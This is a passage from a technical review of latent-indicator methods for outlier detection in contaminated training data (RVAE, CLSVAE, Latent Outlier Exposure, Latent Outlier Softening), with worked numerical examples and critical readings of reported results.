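*Robust Variational Autoencoders for Outlier Detection and Repair of Mixed-Type Data* (Eduardo, Nazábal and colleagues, 2020) puts the hidden indicator inside the VAE, with one indicator for every cell of a table. Suppose a vet keeps a table with one row per animal and columns for species, breed, age and weight. If one weight is mistyped, the rest of that row is still useful. A weight of 40 kg is an error for a cat but not for a large dog, so the model has to judge each cell using the rest of its row.

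Their model, RVAE, gives the cell in column d a gate s_d, equal to 1 if the cell is clean and 0 if it is an outlier. A clean cell comes from the decoder and an outlier cell from a simple fixed density p_0:

p(x | z, s) = Π_d p_θ(x_d | z)^(s_d) · p_0(x_d)^(1 − s_d)

The exponents select one of the two densities for each cell. Each gate is 1 with prior probability π, which here is the share of clean cells, not of ID rows.

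There are now two kinds of hidden variable, the code and the gates. The ELBO needs a trial distribution for each, and RVAE treats them as independent once the row is known. Write q_d for the trial probability that s_d = 1. For one row,

ELBO = Σ_d { q_d E[log p_θ(x_d|z)] + (1 − q_d) log p_0(x_d) }
− Σ_d { q_d log(q_d/π) + (1 − q_d) log[(1 − q_d)/(1 − π)] }
− KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first line measures how well the two densities fit the cells. The second penalises gate probabilities that depart from the prior, and the third is the same as in an ordinary VAE.

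To find the best q_d, hold both networks fixed and set the derivative to zero:

E[log p_θ(x_d|z)] − log p_0(x_d) − log(q_d/π) + log[(1 − q_d)/(1 − π)] = 0

Collecting the terms in q_d gives

log[q_d/(1 − q_d)] = log[π/(1 − π)] + E[log p_θ(x_d|z) − log p_0(x_d)]

This is Bayes' rule in odds form again, except that the log-density is averaged over codes, so q_d only approximates the true posterior. It is still the exact optimum of this bound, and computing it requires no extra weights.

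The decoder's weights θ appear only in the first line of the ELBO, and p_0 has no weights to train. The gradient for one row is therefore

∇_θ ELBO = Σ_d q_d E[∇_θ log p_θ(x_d|z)]

A cell with a gate probability of 0.01 contributes 1% of the gradient it would in an ordinary VAE. The same weights apply to the reconstruction gradients that reach the encoder.

In this invented example, a data column is scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one row, the decoder predicts a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The outlier distribution p_0 is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the encoder is assumed to be certain of the code, so there is no average over codes to take. The last two columns of the table show the size of the cell's gradient with respect to the predicted mean, which for a Gaussian is the error divided by the variance.

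| Cell value | p_θ/p_0 | q_d if π = 0.2 | q_d if π = 0.95 | q_d if π = 0.99 | Pull, ordinary VAE | Pull, RVAE at π = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 0.50 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 0.073 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 3.0 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.0009 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.009 |

In an ordinary VAE, the cell at 3.0 pulls on the decoder more than twelve times as hard as the cell at 0.7. The gate removes almost all of that pull. The borderline cell at 2.0 keeps more than half its weight and, because its error is larger, still pulls over four times as hard as the cell at 0.7. The gate therefore protects the decoder well against gross errors but much less against moderate ones.

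RVAE recomputes the gates for each batch and then takes a gradient step on the two networks. Eduardo and colleagues also built a version in which a separate network, with a hidden layer of 400 units, outputs the gate probabilities. This version was worse at repairing cells on all four datasets and worse at finding outliers on three, with similar results on the fourth. They suggest this is because the network lags behind the exact optimum, and because there may be too few outliers for it to learn where the boundary lies. The comparison favours computing the gates over learning to predict them, but it is not evidence of overfitting to labels, since neither version uses any.

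### Fixing the outlier density and the prior

For a categorical column with C categories, p_0 gives each category probability 1/C. For a numerical column, it is the broad Gaussian of the example, with its width S set to 2. Neither distribution can adapt to the data, so p_0 cannot learn to fit the whole table, and the clean and outlier components cannot swap roles.

A fixed p_0 also gives every column a reference point. With ten categories and π = 0.95, the gate probability falls below 0.5 when the decoder gives the observed category a probability of less than 0.1/19, or about 0.5%. A wrong entry that is plausible in context, such as one common dog breed typed in place of another, easily stays above this threshold.

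The reference point matters most when scoring whole rows. An ordinary VAE scores a row by adding up the log-likelihoods of its cells. Numerical columns can dominate this total because their likelihoods are densities, which can be any positive number, while those of categorical columns are probabilities of at most 1. RVAE scores a row by −Σ_d log q_d, which puts both types on one scale, and this score detected outlier rows better than the same model's log-likelihoods did.

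Eduardo and colleagues set π to 0.95 throughout, reasoning that most data are usually clean. The true share of clean cells in their tests ranged from 0.90 to 0.998, so the prior was wrong nearly everywhere. Where the true share was 0.998, the prior implied 25 times the true share of outliers.

They also varied π from 0.2 to 0.99. Higher values generally gave better detection, though it declined slightly close to 1. Repairs were worse towards both ends of the range. The example above suggests why. At π = 0.2, an ordinary cell at 0.7 counts for only half, so the decoder learns slowly from clean data. At π = 1, every gate is open and the model is an ordinary VAE. For a fixed decoder, π does not affect the ranking of cells within a column, so changes in cell-level detection must come from the effect of π on training.

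Akrami and colleagues' model, also called RVAE, replaces the likelihood term of the ELBO with one based on the β-divergence, a measure of mismatch from robust statistics. It has no gate, gate prior or outlier density. Differentiating the objective for Gaussian outputs shows that each sample's gradient is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(−β · squared error/2σ²), so samples with large reconstruction errors count for less. On the simulated brain damage, this change raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.85.

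The strength β is harder to choose than π, the prior share of clean cells, which a user can at least guess before training. If β is too small, the model behaves like an ordinary VAE, and if it is too large, the model rejects normal samples as well. With 10% outliers, the best value was about 0.01 for digits contaminated with letters and 0.0007 for a Gaussian model of clothing images. Akrami and colleagues propose choosing β by eye from reconstructions of artificial noise images.

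Models of this kind are still appearing. *Variational Outlier-Robust Gaussian Process Regression with Generative Modeling* (Majal and Chughtai, 2026) gives each observation in a regression model its own contamination variable and fits the model with a variational form of EM. The method is as accurate as robust alternatives, and in several cases more accurate.

### Tests on corrupted tables

Eduardo and colleagues tested RVAE on four public tables: Wine (6,497 rows), Adult (32,561), Credit Default (30,000) and Letter (20,000). The first three mix numerical and categorical columns, and Letter is wholly categorical. The researchers corrupted 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the rows, changing a random 20% of the cells in each, which amounts to between 0.2% and 10% of all cells. In the main tests, they added Gaussian noise with five times the column's standard deviation to numerical cells and replaced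 categorical entries with another category chosen at random.

The baselines included isolation forests and one-class support vector machines, two standard detectors that score only whole rows. Others modelled each column separately, and one split the table into an autoencoder reconstruction and a sparse set of errors. The two most informative comparisons were with an ordinary VAE with a penalty on large weights, and with a set of "conditional predictors", separate networks that each predict one column from the rest.

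The score was average precision, which is the share of flagged items that are outliers, averaged as one moves down the ranking. A random ranking scores about the outlier fraction. On average over the four tables, RVAE matched the conditional predictors at finding bad cells and beat the other methods. It matched the conditional predictors at finding bad rows only at the higher corruption levels. It also produced the most accurate repairs on average, though its repairs of categorical cells were slightly worse than those of the best method. The methods ranked similarly under several other kinds of random noise.

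The margins were modest. Averaged across datasets and noise levels, the t-tests for cell detection gave p-values of 0.070 against the VAE and 0.121 against the conditional predictors. But the baselines were tuned on a validation set, 10% of each table, in which every corrupted cell was known, while RVAE used the same two settings throughout. The VAE's best weight penalty varied a hundredfold between tables, and its performance dropped sharply without tuning. A user with no labelled errors could not have tuned the baselines this way.

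A supplementary test on ten datasets comes closer to the problem of unknown classes. It treated some classes as normal and others as outliers, so whole rows were anomalous and no individual cell was damaged. RVAE averaged an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.801 for ABDA, a Bayesian density model, and scored higher on seven of the ten datasets. Shuttle alone accounts for about two-fifths of the average gap (0.999 against 0.786). On Aloi and Speech, RVAE scored only 0.55 and 0.56, little better than chance, so its gate can almost entirely miss some unknown classes.

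### Errors that repeat

The noise in the main tests was random, so the damaged cells had little in common. Many real errors are systematic: a sensor adds the same offset to each reading, a program writes a default value into empty fields, or a watermark covers the same corner of every photograph from one source.

In *Picket*, Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020) tested RVAE on random and systematic noise. They created the systematic noise by adding a constant to numerical cells and replacing categorical values with wrong ones, using a fixed rule that depended on another column. With 20% of the rows corrupted, RVAE detected random noise quite well, but its AUROC was much lower for systematic noise. The prior does not explain the difference, because RVAE assumes by default that 5% of cells are corrupted, and the actual share was about 6% (about 30% of the cells in each corrupted row).

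They report exact figures for a related task, in which a small classifier uses RVAE's cell probabilities to flag rows that a downstream model misclassifies because of corruption. On wine data with logistic regression as the downstream model, the small classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 for random noise and 0.50 for systematic noise. The score of a classifier using only the raw columns fell much less, from 0.77 to 0.69. On two other tables, of census records and household incomes, the RVAE-based score fell by less than 0.07.

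The gate formula explains how this can happen. Suppose a fault writes 3.0, the cell value from the earlier example, into the same column of every fifth row. Early in training, the decoder might predict a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every cell. At π = 0.95, each faulty cell then has a gate probability of 0.57, so it trains the decoder at more than half weight. These errors all pull the predictions in the same direction, so they don't partly cancel as random errors do. Once the decoder has learned to predict 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, for rows with the fault, p_θ/p_0 is about 12 and the gate probability is 0.996. Under a decoder that had not learned the fault, the same cell would have a gate probability of 0.0009.

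Better optimisation would not help, because the ELBO is higher when the decoder learns the fault. Learning it raises the log-likelihood of each faulty cell by about 5.5, or 1.1 per row on average. The latent code then has to record whether the fault is present, which adds at least 0.5 per row to the KL term, the entropy of an event with probability 0.2. For a random error, the code would also have to record which cell is wrong and its value, which can increase the KL term by more than the gain in log-likelihood.

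Without labels, the gate relies on how badly the decoder predicts each cell, which separates clean cells from dirty ones only while the dirty cells stay hard to predict. Stopping early can help. *Picket*'s own model removes suspicious rows after the first few epochs, and in three test settings this found corrupted rows better than waiting until training had converged. But predictable outliers can be fitted sooner than clean data. Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas found that rows crafted by an attacker, which cluster in a few places, had unusually low losses early in training, so they had to remove rows at both ends of the loss distribution.

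An unknown class is closer to a systematic error than to random noise. Three thousand photographs of foxes, for example, share ears, muzzles and fur, so a decoder that can learn to reconstruct cats can also learn to reconstruct foxes.

### Splitting the latent space

In *Repairing Systematic Outliers by Learning Clean Subspaces in VAEs*, Eduardo, Xu and colleagues (2022) address systematic errors. They treat a damaged photograph as a clean photograph plus an error pattern, so describing it should take more information than describing the clean version. They call this assumption the compression hypothesis. Their model, CLSVAE, applies one indicator, s, to a whole image and splits the image's code of 15 numbers into ten that describe the clean content (z_c) and five that describe the error (z_d).

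A single decoder serves both cases:

p(x | z, s) = p_θ(x | [z_c; z_ε])^s · p_θ(x | [z_c; z_d])^(1 − s)

Square brackets mean that the two lists are joined, and z_ε is random noise of the same length as z_d. For an inlier, the last five inputs carry no information, so the decoder must rebuild the image from z_c alone. For an outlier, the decoder can also use z_d to produce the error. z_d can vary more than z_c because its prior has a standard deviation of 5, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for z_c. To repair a photograph, one keeps z_c, sets the other five inputs to zero and runs the decoder.

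Unlike a fixed p_0, this outlier density is learned, so it could come to model the inliers too. The architecture doesn't prevent this, because the outlier branch can use everything the clean branch uses plus five more numbers. The labels have to prevent it instead. A user marks a small "trusted set" of images as inliers or outliers, including a few examples of each type of error, but does not have to repair any of the images.

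For unlabelled images, a small classifier takes z_c and z_d and outputs the gate probability q, which weights the two branches in the ELBO as in RVAE. For trusted images, the ELBO uses the known value of s, and the classifier is also trained on their labels through a separate loss. This loss is multiplied by 100 or 1,000 because the trusted set is small. If labelled inliers outnumber labelled outliers, the outliers receive proportionally more weight. A last term penalises statistical dependence between z_c and z_d, to stop the clean code from storing information about the error.

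### How many labels the split needs

Eduardo, Xu and colleagues tested CLSVAE on 5,000 synthetic images of simple shapes, 70,000 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST and 1,965 images of one person's face (Frey-Faces). They damaged between 15% and 45% of the images by drawing lines across them or placing 6 × 6 pixel squares on them, always in the same positions for a given error type. The trusted set held 5, 10, 25 or 50 images for each kind of clean content and each type of error. Fashion-MNIST has ten clothing classes and eight error types, so its trusted set held 90 to 900 images, or 0.12% to 1.28% of the data.

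Among the baselines, VAE-L2 is a strongly regularised VAE trained without labels, while CVAE receives the true label of every training image. VAEGMM and CCVAE are semi-supervised and use the same trusted set as CLSVAE. The table gives average precision for detection at 35% damage with ten trusted images per class. A random ranking would score about 0.35.

| Model | Labels | Shapes | Fashion-MNIST | Frey-Faces |
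|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-L2 | none | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| CVAE | all | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| VAEGMM | trusted set | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| CCVAE | trusted set | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| CLSVAE, no dependence penalty | trusted set | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| CLSVAE | trusted set | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The unlabelled VAE falls well behind on clothing, as one would expect if it has learned the errors. It does well on the shapes, however, so an unlabelled model can succeed even when the errors are repeated. The clean shape images are simple enough that strong regularisation can preserve them while suppressing the lines. The model's success therefore depends on how hard the errors are to model compared with the clean data.

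CVAE detects outliers at close to chance on clothing, even though it has every label. It uses the labels to condition its encoder and decoder but still ranks images by reconstruction likelihood, so its failure is weak evidence about how many labels are needed. VAEGMM and CCVAE are fairer comparisons. CCVAE's detection is indistinguishable from CLSVAE's, given standard errors of 0.08 to 0.09 on clothing, and it stays close at other damage levels and trusted-set sizes. VAEGMM does worse on two of the three datasets, and Eduardo, Xu and colleagues think it probably needs somewhat larger trusted sets.

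As the trusted set grew, all the semi-supervised models detected outliers better, and CLSVAE and CCVAE also repaired damaged pixels better. CLSVAE's advantage in repair was largest when the trusted set was small or the damage widespread. On clothing images with ten labels per class, its standardised error on damaged pixels was 0.57, against 1.72 for CCVAE and 3.16 for VAEGMM. The headline claim of a 58% reduction compares CLSVAE with the nearest baseline, the unlabelled VAE, whose error was 1.36. The standard error on that 1.36 is 1.14, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

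The results for the smallest sets are probably optimistic as well. The researchers chose each model's settings at 25 labels per class and then used them at every size, so the runs with 5 or 10 labels per class benefited indirectly from labels that a real user would not have. They also tuned the settings on the trusted set itself.

Comparing the three semi-supervised models gives indirect evidence about whether detectors with more weights need more labels. VAEGMM's detector takes the raw image as input, and its layer sizes imply about 182,000 weights for a 28 × 28 image. CLSVAE's detector has about 160, and CCVAE's has two, a multiplier and an offset applied to a single latent number. VAEGMM did worst with ten labels per class on shapes and clothing, but it nearly matched the others on faces. These results are consistent with overfitting but don't establish it as the cause, because the models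 differ in many other ways. The classification loss also trains the encoders of CLSVAE and CCVAE, which have far more weights than their detectors.

For a pool with unknown classes, the bigger obstacle is that CLSVAE's trusted set must contain labelled examples of every type of outlier. The forty labelled cats and dogs are all inliers, so someone would have to find and label a few foxes, rabbits and horses before training.

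## Latent Outlier Exposure: assigning labels under a fixed contamination rate

CLSVAE needs a few labelled outliers of every type. Outlier exposure avoids this labelling by training a detector on normal data and a ready-made auxiliary set of outliers, such as images from another dataset, with an added loss that teaches the detector to tell the two apart. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) reports that the learned cues also work on types of outlier missing from the auxiliary set.

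A contaminated training set contains unlabelled outliers. In *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed inferring the missing labels during training and learning from the suspected outliers too. Their method, LOE, keeps a free binary variable for each sample and requires the user to specify the contamination rate in advance.

### Two losses and a quota

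LOE computes two losses from the same network f_θ: L_in, which should be low for ID samples, and L_out, which should be low for OOD samples. Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to place normal samples close to a point c, gives a simple pair:

L_in(x) = ‖f_θ(x) − c‖²

L_out(x) = 1 / ‖f_θ(x) − c‖²

Minimising L_in pulls a sample towards the centre c, and minimising L_out pushes it away. The indicator selects which loss applies:

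L(θ, s) = Σ { s_i L_in(x_i) + (1 − s_i) L_out(x_i) }

Because the losses share weights, pushing a fox away from the centre also changes where the network places cats. After training, LOE scores new samples with L_in alone, since future outliers may not resemble those in the training pool.

With unrestricted indicators, this objective has useless solutions. The network could send every sample to c and label them all ID, for a total loss of zero. It could also send everything far away and label it all OOD, for a loss close to zero. LOE rules out both by fixing the number of OOD labels:

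Σ (1 − s_i) = (1 − π) N

Here N is the number of samples and 1 − π is the contamination that the user assumes.

Training alternates between updating the labels and updating the network's weights. With the weights fixed, switching a sample from ID to OOD changes the objective by L_out − L_in, so the best labelling marks the (1 − π)N samples with the largest L_in − L_out as OOD. LOE then fixes the labels and takes one gradient step on the weights. It does this batch by batch, after a short warm-up (two epochs on image data) that treats every sample as ID.

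Applying the quota to each batch causes some errors even if the ranking is perfect. One detector that Qiu and colleagues tested used batches of ten, so at 10% contamination LOE had to label exactly one image in each batch as OOD. About 35% of random batches of ten contain no outlier (0.9¹⁰), and in those the labelled image is always normal. In batches of 500, only about 5% of the OOD labels would be wrong for this reason.

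### Labelling ten photographs

In this invented example, only cats count as normal, and a pool of ten photographs contains eight cats and two foxes. With the contamination rate fixed at 20%, Latent Outlier Exposure must label exactly two photographs as out-of-distribution.

| Photograph | L_in | L_out | L_in − L_out | Assigned label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0.20 | 5.00 | −4.80 | ID |
| Cat 2 | 0.25 | 4.00 | −3.75 | ID |
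| Cat 3 | 0.40 | 2.50 | −2.10 | ID |
| Cat 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −1.50 | ID |
| Cat 5 | 0.80 | 1.25 | −0.45 | ID |
| Cat 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | ID |
| Fox 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.45 | ID |
| Cat 7 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 0.98 | ID |
| Cat 8 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | OOD |
| Fox 2 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 3.75 | OOD |

LOE correctly marks fox 2 as out-of-distribution, but it also marks cat 8, perhaps an unusual breed, instead of fox 1. The objective is 6.75 with these labels and 7.80 with the correct ones, so the wrong labelling is the better solution at the current weights.

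The next gradient step pushes cat 8 outwards and pulls fox 1 inwards, so both mistakes tend to recur in the next round. The shared weights can counteract this, because cat 8 resembles the seven cats that the same step pulls inwards and may move with them.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the procedure converges to a local optimum because each update lowers the objective and the losses are bounded from below. As with the guarantee for EM, this doesn't establish which optimum it reaches. The argument also doesn't strictly cover training in batches, where a step that lowers the loss on one batch can raise the total loss.

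A very flexible network makes the problem worse. There are 45 ways to choose two photographs out of ten, and for any pair, such a network could bring the objective close to zero by placing that pair far from the centre and the other eight at the centre. The correct labels then no longer give a lower objective than wrong ones. LOE relies on the network learning the common pattern first, so that after the warm-up most cats lie closer to the centre than most foxes.

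### Why the losses need not be likelihoods

If L_in were −log p_in and L_out were −log p_out, the objective would be the negative log-likelihood of a mixture with known indicators, apart from the terms in π. LOE doesn't require the losses to be negative log-densities, because the labelling step uses only the ranking of samples by L_in − L_out, and the gradient step needs only losses that push the model's parameters in opposing directions. For example, adding a constant to L_out would change a posterior computed by Bayes' rule but not LOE's labels.

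This freedom lets LOE use self-supervised losses, which Qiu and colleagues say often work better than likelihoods. Their main choice is neural transformation learning (NTL), which learns several ways of transforming a sample. On normal data, it trains each transformed view to resemble the original and to differ from the other views. A number p_k between 0 and 1 measures how well view k does this, and the two losses are

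L_in(x) = −Σ log p_k

L_out(x) = −Σ log(1 − p_k)

L_in − L_out is not the log of any posterior odds, so zero is not a meaningful cut-off. In the table, a cut-off at zero would mark four photographs as OOD. EM can update π by averaging the posteriors, but averaging LOE's labels only gives back the contamination rate that the user assumed.

### Soft labels

Qiu and colleagues found that the hard labels could be overconfident, so they added a soft version. It selects the same number of suspected outliers but sets their indicators to 0.5, which trains the network on the average of the two losses, (L_in + L_out)/2, for those samples. The value 0.5 is fixed rather than a posterior probability, so fox 2 and cat 8 both receive it even though fox 2 is much farther out.

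With the Deep SVDD losses, this average is lowest at a squared distance of 1. The hard version pushes cat 8 outwards from 2.0, whereas the soft version pulls it inwards with 37.5% of the strength of a full ID label. With NTL, the average is lowest when every p_k is 0.5. The soft version therefore moves suspected samples towards a neutral position. This reduces the damage from wrongly suspecting a cat, but the network also learns less from a correctly suspected fox.

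*Robust and Explainable Detector of Time Series Anomaly via Augmenting Multiclass Pseudo-Anomalies* (2025) softens labels for a similar reason, but derives them from assumed probabilities of mislabelling in each direction.

### Results on images and tables

Qiu and colleagues tested LOE on CIFAR-10 by treating each class in turn as normal and contaminating it with images from the other nine. NTL used features from a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The AUROCs below are for 10% contamination, with LOE given the correct rate.

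| Training | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated (every sample counts as normal) | 0.913 | 0.850 |
| Filtering (suspected outliers dropped) | 0.935 | 0.891 |
| LOE, hard | 0.949 | 0.929 |
| LOE, soft | 0.949 | 0.925 |
| Clean data | 0.957 | 0.947 |

The filtering baseline selects suspects from each batch much as LOE does, but discards them. LOE beat it by 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and by up to 0.038 on Fashion-MNIST, so these gaps are a fair estimate of what the network gains by learning from the suspects. LOE also beat filtering by about 0.02 with MHRot, a detector that predicts how an image has been rotated or shifted. MHRot is the detector that uses batches of ten, so LOE can tolerate a substantial share of wrong OOD labels.

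The tabular tests covered 30 datasets. With NTL, the soft version had a lower F1 score than untreated training on only one dataset, and the hard version on four. Some results beat training on clean data. On Speech, the soft version scored 51 out of 100 with contaminated data, compared with about 10 with clean data. Qiu and colleagues take such cases as evidence that unlabelled anomalies can improve a detector. But they created the contamination by adding noise to anomalies from the test set. They used a large amount of noise to limit leakage, but the training outliers were still altered copies of test anomalies.

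The tables also suggest that LOE can end up in very different optima. On Optdigits, the soft version averaged 59 over five runs with a standard deviation of 48, which is consistent with three nearly perfect runs and two complete failures.

### When hard labels make the detector worse

The hard version performed worse than training with no correction for outliers on surveillance video of a pedestrian walkway, where the outliers are frames with unusual objects or events.

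| Contamination | Untreated | Filtering | LOE, hard | LOE, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.852 | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.868 |
| 20% | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.596 | 0.792 |
| About 30% | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.568 | 0.715 |

At 20% contamination, hard labels reduced the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.596, while soft labels raised it to 0.792. The two versions differ only in how strongly they treat suspected outliers as outliers, so the strength of the hard labels probably caused the drop. In discussing a two-dimensional toy example, Qiu and colleagues warn that hard LOE may overfit, especially when it marks normal samples as anomalies, citing their experiments. They do not report how many video frames LOE mislabelled, which would have tested this explanation directly.

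One possible factor is that the video tests trained the feature extractor along with the detector, which gave the network many more weights to fit to wrong labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because the extractor was frozen on MVTEC, a set of industrial images, and the hard version still located defects less well than untreated training. The gap was slight at 10% contamination (0.960 against 0.962) and clear at 20% (0.933 against 0.951).

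This is overfitting to inferred labels, which differs from overfitting to a small labelled set. LOE labels every sample in the pool using the network's own ranking, and some of those labels are wrong. If the network keeps wrongly ranking the same breed of cat as an outlier, a better ranking or weaker labels can help, but more unlabelled photographs will not. With a training set of only forty correctly labelled cats and dogs, there are too few labels to determine all the weights, and the remedy is more labels or fewer trainable weights.

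In *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, some of which could be outliers. NTL, on frozen features, reached an AUROC of 0.956. MHRot, which learns from raw images, reached only 0.640, but adding the unlabelled pool with soft LOE raised this to 0.869. On Fashion-MNIST, MHRot scored 0.915 from the 20 labels alone, so training on a small labelled set does not always cause a collapse.

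LOE classifies samples as ID or OOD by sorting their losses, without a separate detector. Its failure on video shows that a method without such a detector can overfit, because the main network can learn wrong labels just as well. The failure is not evidence about whether a parameterised detector overfits a few labels.

### Choosing the contamination rate

The pool alone does not identify π, so LOE's quota has to come from outside knowledge. Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong quota by varying the true and assumed contamination rates separately on CIFAR-10 with NTL. When the assumed rate was off by five percentage points, hard LOE lost at most 0.014 AUROC. Hard and soft LOE always beat training that ignored the contamination, and soft LOE also beat filtering when the assumed rate was off by up to 15 points.

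Suppose 500 of 10,000 samples are outliers but the user assumes 10%. LOE must then label at least 500 normal samples as OOD, about 5% of the normal data. If the true rate is 10% and the user assumes 5%, at least 500 of the 1,000 outliers are labelled ID. The detector tolerated errors of this size on CIFAR-10, where hard and soft labels had worked equally well. The study does not cover the video data, where hard labels failed. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *RoCA* that LOE was not tested on uncontaminated data, where any quota above zero makes every OOD label wrong. Their time-series detector borrows LOE's idea of pushing suspected anomalies away, and its formulation still includes a contamination share.

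Li and colleagues estimate the rate by asking an expert to label a few samples. They choose a varied set, which over-represents unusual samples, so they correct for this with weights. If a given score is twice as common among the labelled samples as in the pool, a labelled outlier with that score counts as half. With 40 labels and a true contamination of 10%, the estimates on CIFAR-10 averaged 12.0% with a spread of 4.4 points. Labelling 40 samples at random would give a similar spread, 4.7 points, so the method's advantage is that the same varied labels also train the detector. Detectors trained with the estimated rate performed about as well as those given the true one. The expert must still be able to recognise outliers, and the forty labelled cats and dogs include none.

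*Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2022) estimates the contamination rate without labels. The method runs several detectors on the pool and fits a mixture model to their scores to obtain a probability distribution over the rate. On 22 datasets, thresholds based on the distribution's mean gave better detection than several alternatives. The mixture model adds the assumption needed to identify the rate, so the estimate depends on outliers standing out in the scores.

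Recent work more often avoids the contamination rate than estimates it. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, still describe estimating it as a challenge. Their method leaves the contaminated detector unchanged and, at test time, adds a second normality score divided by a constant β. The user doesn't have to choose a contamination rate but does need a reliable second score. On CIFAR-10, the adjustment raised seven detectors from between 0.63 and 0.76 to at least 0.97. But the second score came from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, which scored 0.986 on its own, higher than any of the combinations. On the industrial images of RealIAD, where CLIP alone scored 0.657, the adjustment reduced the best detector from 0.891 to 0.694. A variant that sets β automatically from the test data still reduced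 it to 0.728.

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* also works without a known rate. It tracks how closely an autoencoder reconstructs each sample early in training and removes samples whose histories fall in sparse regions. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) doesn't need the rate either, but it requires a few labelled anomalies and some synthetic ones.

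*Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation* (2026) comes closest to learning the rate within a latent-indicator model. One part of its network predicts the prior probability that an example is contaminated, another models the corrupted values, and Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior for each example. But it addresses supervised data with corrupted targets, not pools with unknown classes. Learning the rate and the outlier distribution together also reintroduces the risk that the model assigns clean data to the outlier component.

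Open-set pools come with labelled ID samples, which LOE does not use. The best-bin estimator could use them to set a quota, but forty are too few. Half of such a pool may also be OOD, whereas Qiu and colleagues tested LOE only up to about 30% contamination.

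## Latent Outlier Softening and ProSub: EM inside semi-supervised training

Latent Outlier Softening (LOS), for text, and ProSub (Wallin and colleagues), for images, are later systems that use the labelled samples LOE does not use. Both estimate the indicator's posterior while a classifier is still learning from few labels. Neither has a separate output head for the ID decision, so we can use them to check whether omitting that head prevents overfitting.

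### Weights in place of a filter

Suppose we have ten labelled business stories and ten labelled technology stories, and the unlabelled pool also contains sport and world news. Pseudo-labelling then trains the classifier to assign football reports to one of the two known classes. *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Text Classification with Latent Outlier Softening* (2023) calls this error the false positive inference problem.

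The obvious remedy is a pipeline that trains an outlier detector on the labelled texts, deletes every pool text the detector flags, and trains the classifier on what remains. Its weakness is that it deletes texts permanently, before any model has learned from the pool.

Latent Outlier Softening (LOS) gives suspected outliers less weight instead of deleting them. It treats whether a sample is in-distribution or out-of-distribution as a latent variable and estimates it with EM during training. It also maximises a weighted entropy, which makes the classifier less certain about probable outliers.

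A simplified model with the same ingredients shows how they fit together. Let K be the number of known classes, ŷ the pseudo-label of a pool text, and p_θ(ŷ|x̃) the probability that the classifier gives this label to an altered copy x̃ of the text. Assume that the pseudo-label of an ID text follows the classifier's probabilities, while the pseudo-label of an OOD text is a random pick from the K classes. The E-step is then Bayes' rule:

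r = π p_θ(ŷ|x̃) / [π p_θ(ŷ|x̃) + (1 − π)/K]

In the M-step, one adjusts the classifier to minimise

−Σ_labelled log p_θ(y|x) − Σ_pool r log p_θ(ŷ|x̃) − η Σ_pool (1 − r) H(p_θ(·|x))

where H is the entropy of the classifier's prediction and η sets the strength of the last term. The first two sums come from the likelihood. The likelihood's OOD part is only (1 − r) log(1/K), which contains no weights, so by itself it teaches the classifier nothing about sport or world news. The entropy term fills that gap by pushing the predictions for probable outliers towards an equal split between the classes.

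With two classes and π = 0.5, a pool story with p_θ = 0.95 gets r = 0.95/1.45, or 0.66, and one with p_θ = 0.6 gets 0.55. The two weights are close because a random pick between two classes is right half the time. With eight classes, the weights rise to 0.88 and 0.83. In both cases, most of the separation has to come from the entropy term, whose effect reinforces itself. A less certain prediction lowers r, and a lower r pushes the prediction further towards uncertainty. This can happen to an unusual technology story as well as to a football report.

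LOS needs no extra network to flag outliers at test time. According to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Adversarial Disagreement Maximization*, it flags a text when the normalised entropy (the entropy divided by its maximum, log K, for K classes) is above 0.5. Their formula also includes an exponent, taken as 1 in the following examples. With two classes, a text counts as ID only if its top class has a probability of at least 0.89. With eight classes, about 0.75 is enough if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other seven.

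### Results on news, questions and encyclopedia entries

Chen and colleagues compare LOS with pipelines on three collections, each with 5,000 unlabelled texts per class. AG News has two ID and two OOD classes, Yahoo has six and four, and DBPedia has eight and six. Each system uses either UDA or MixText as its classifier. UDA trains for consistent predictions on noisy copies of a text, and MixText also blends the representations of different texts. Accuracy treats OOD as one more class, so it covers both classification and detection. The accuracies in the column for calling everything OOD follow from the number of test texts in each class.

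| Collection, labels per ID class | Call everything OOD | Best pipeline | UDA + LOS | MixText + LOS | ADM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 10 | 50.0 | 38.2 | 56.4 | 52.9 | 67.5 |
| AG News, 50 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 75.1 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
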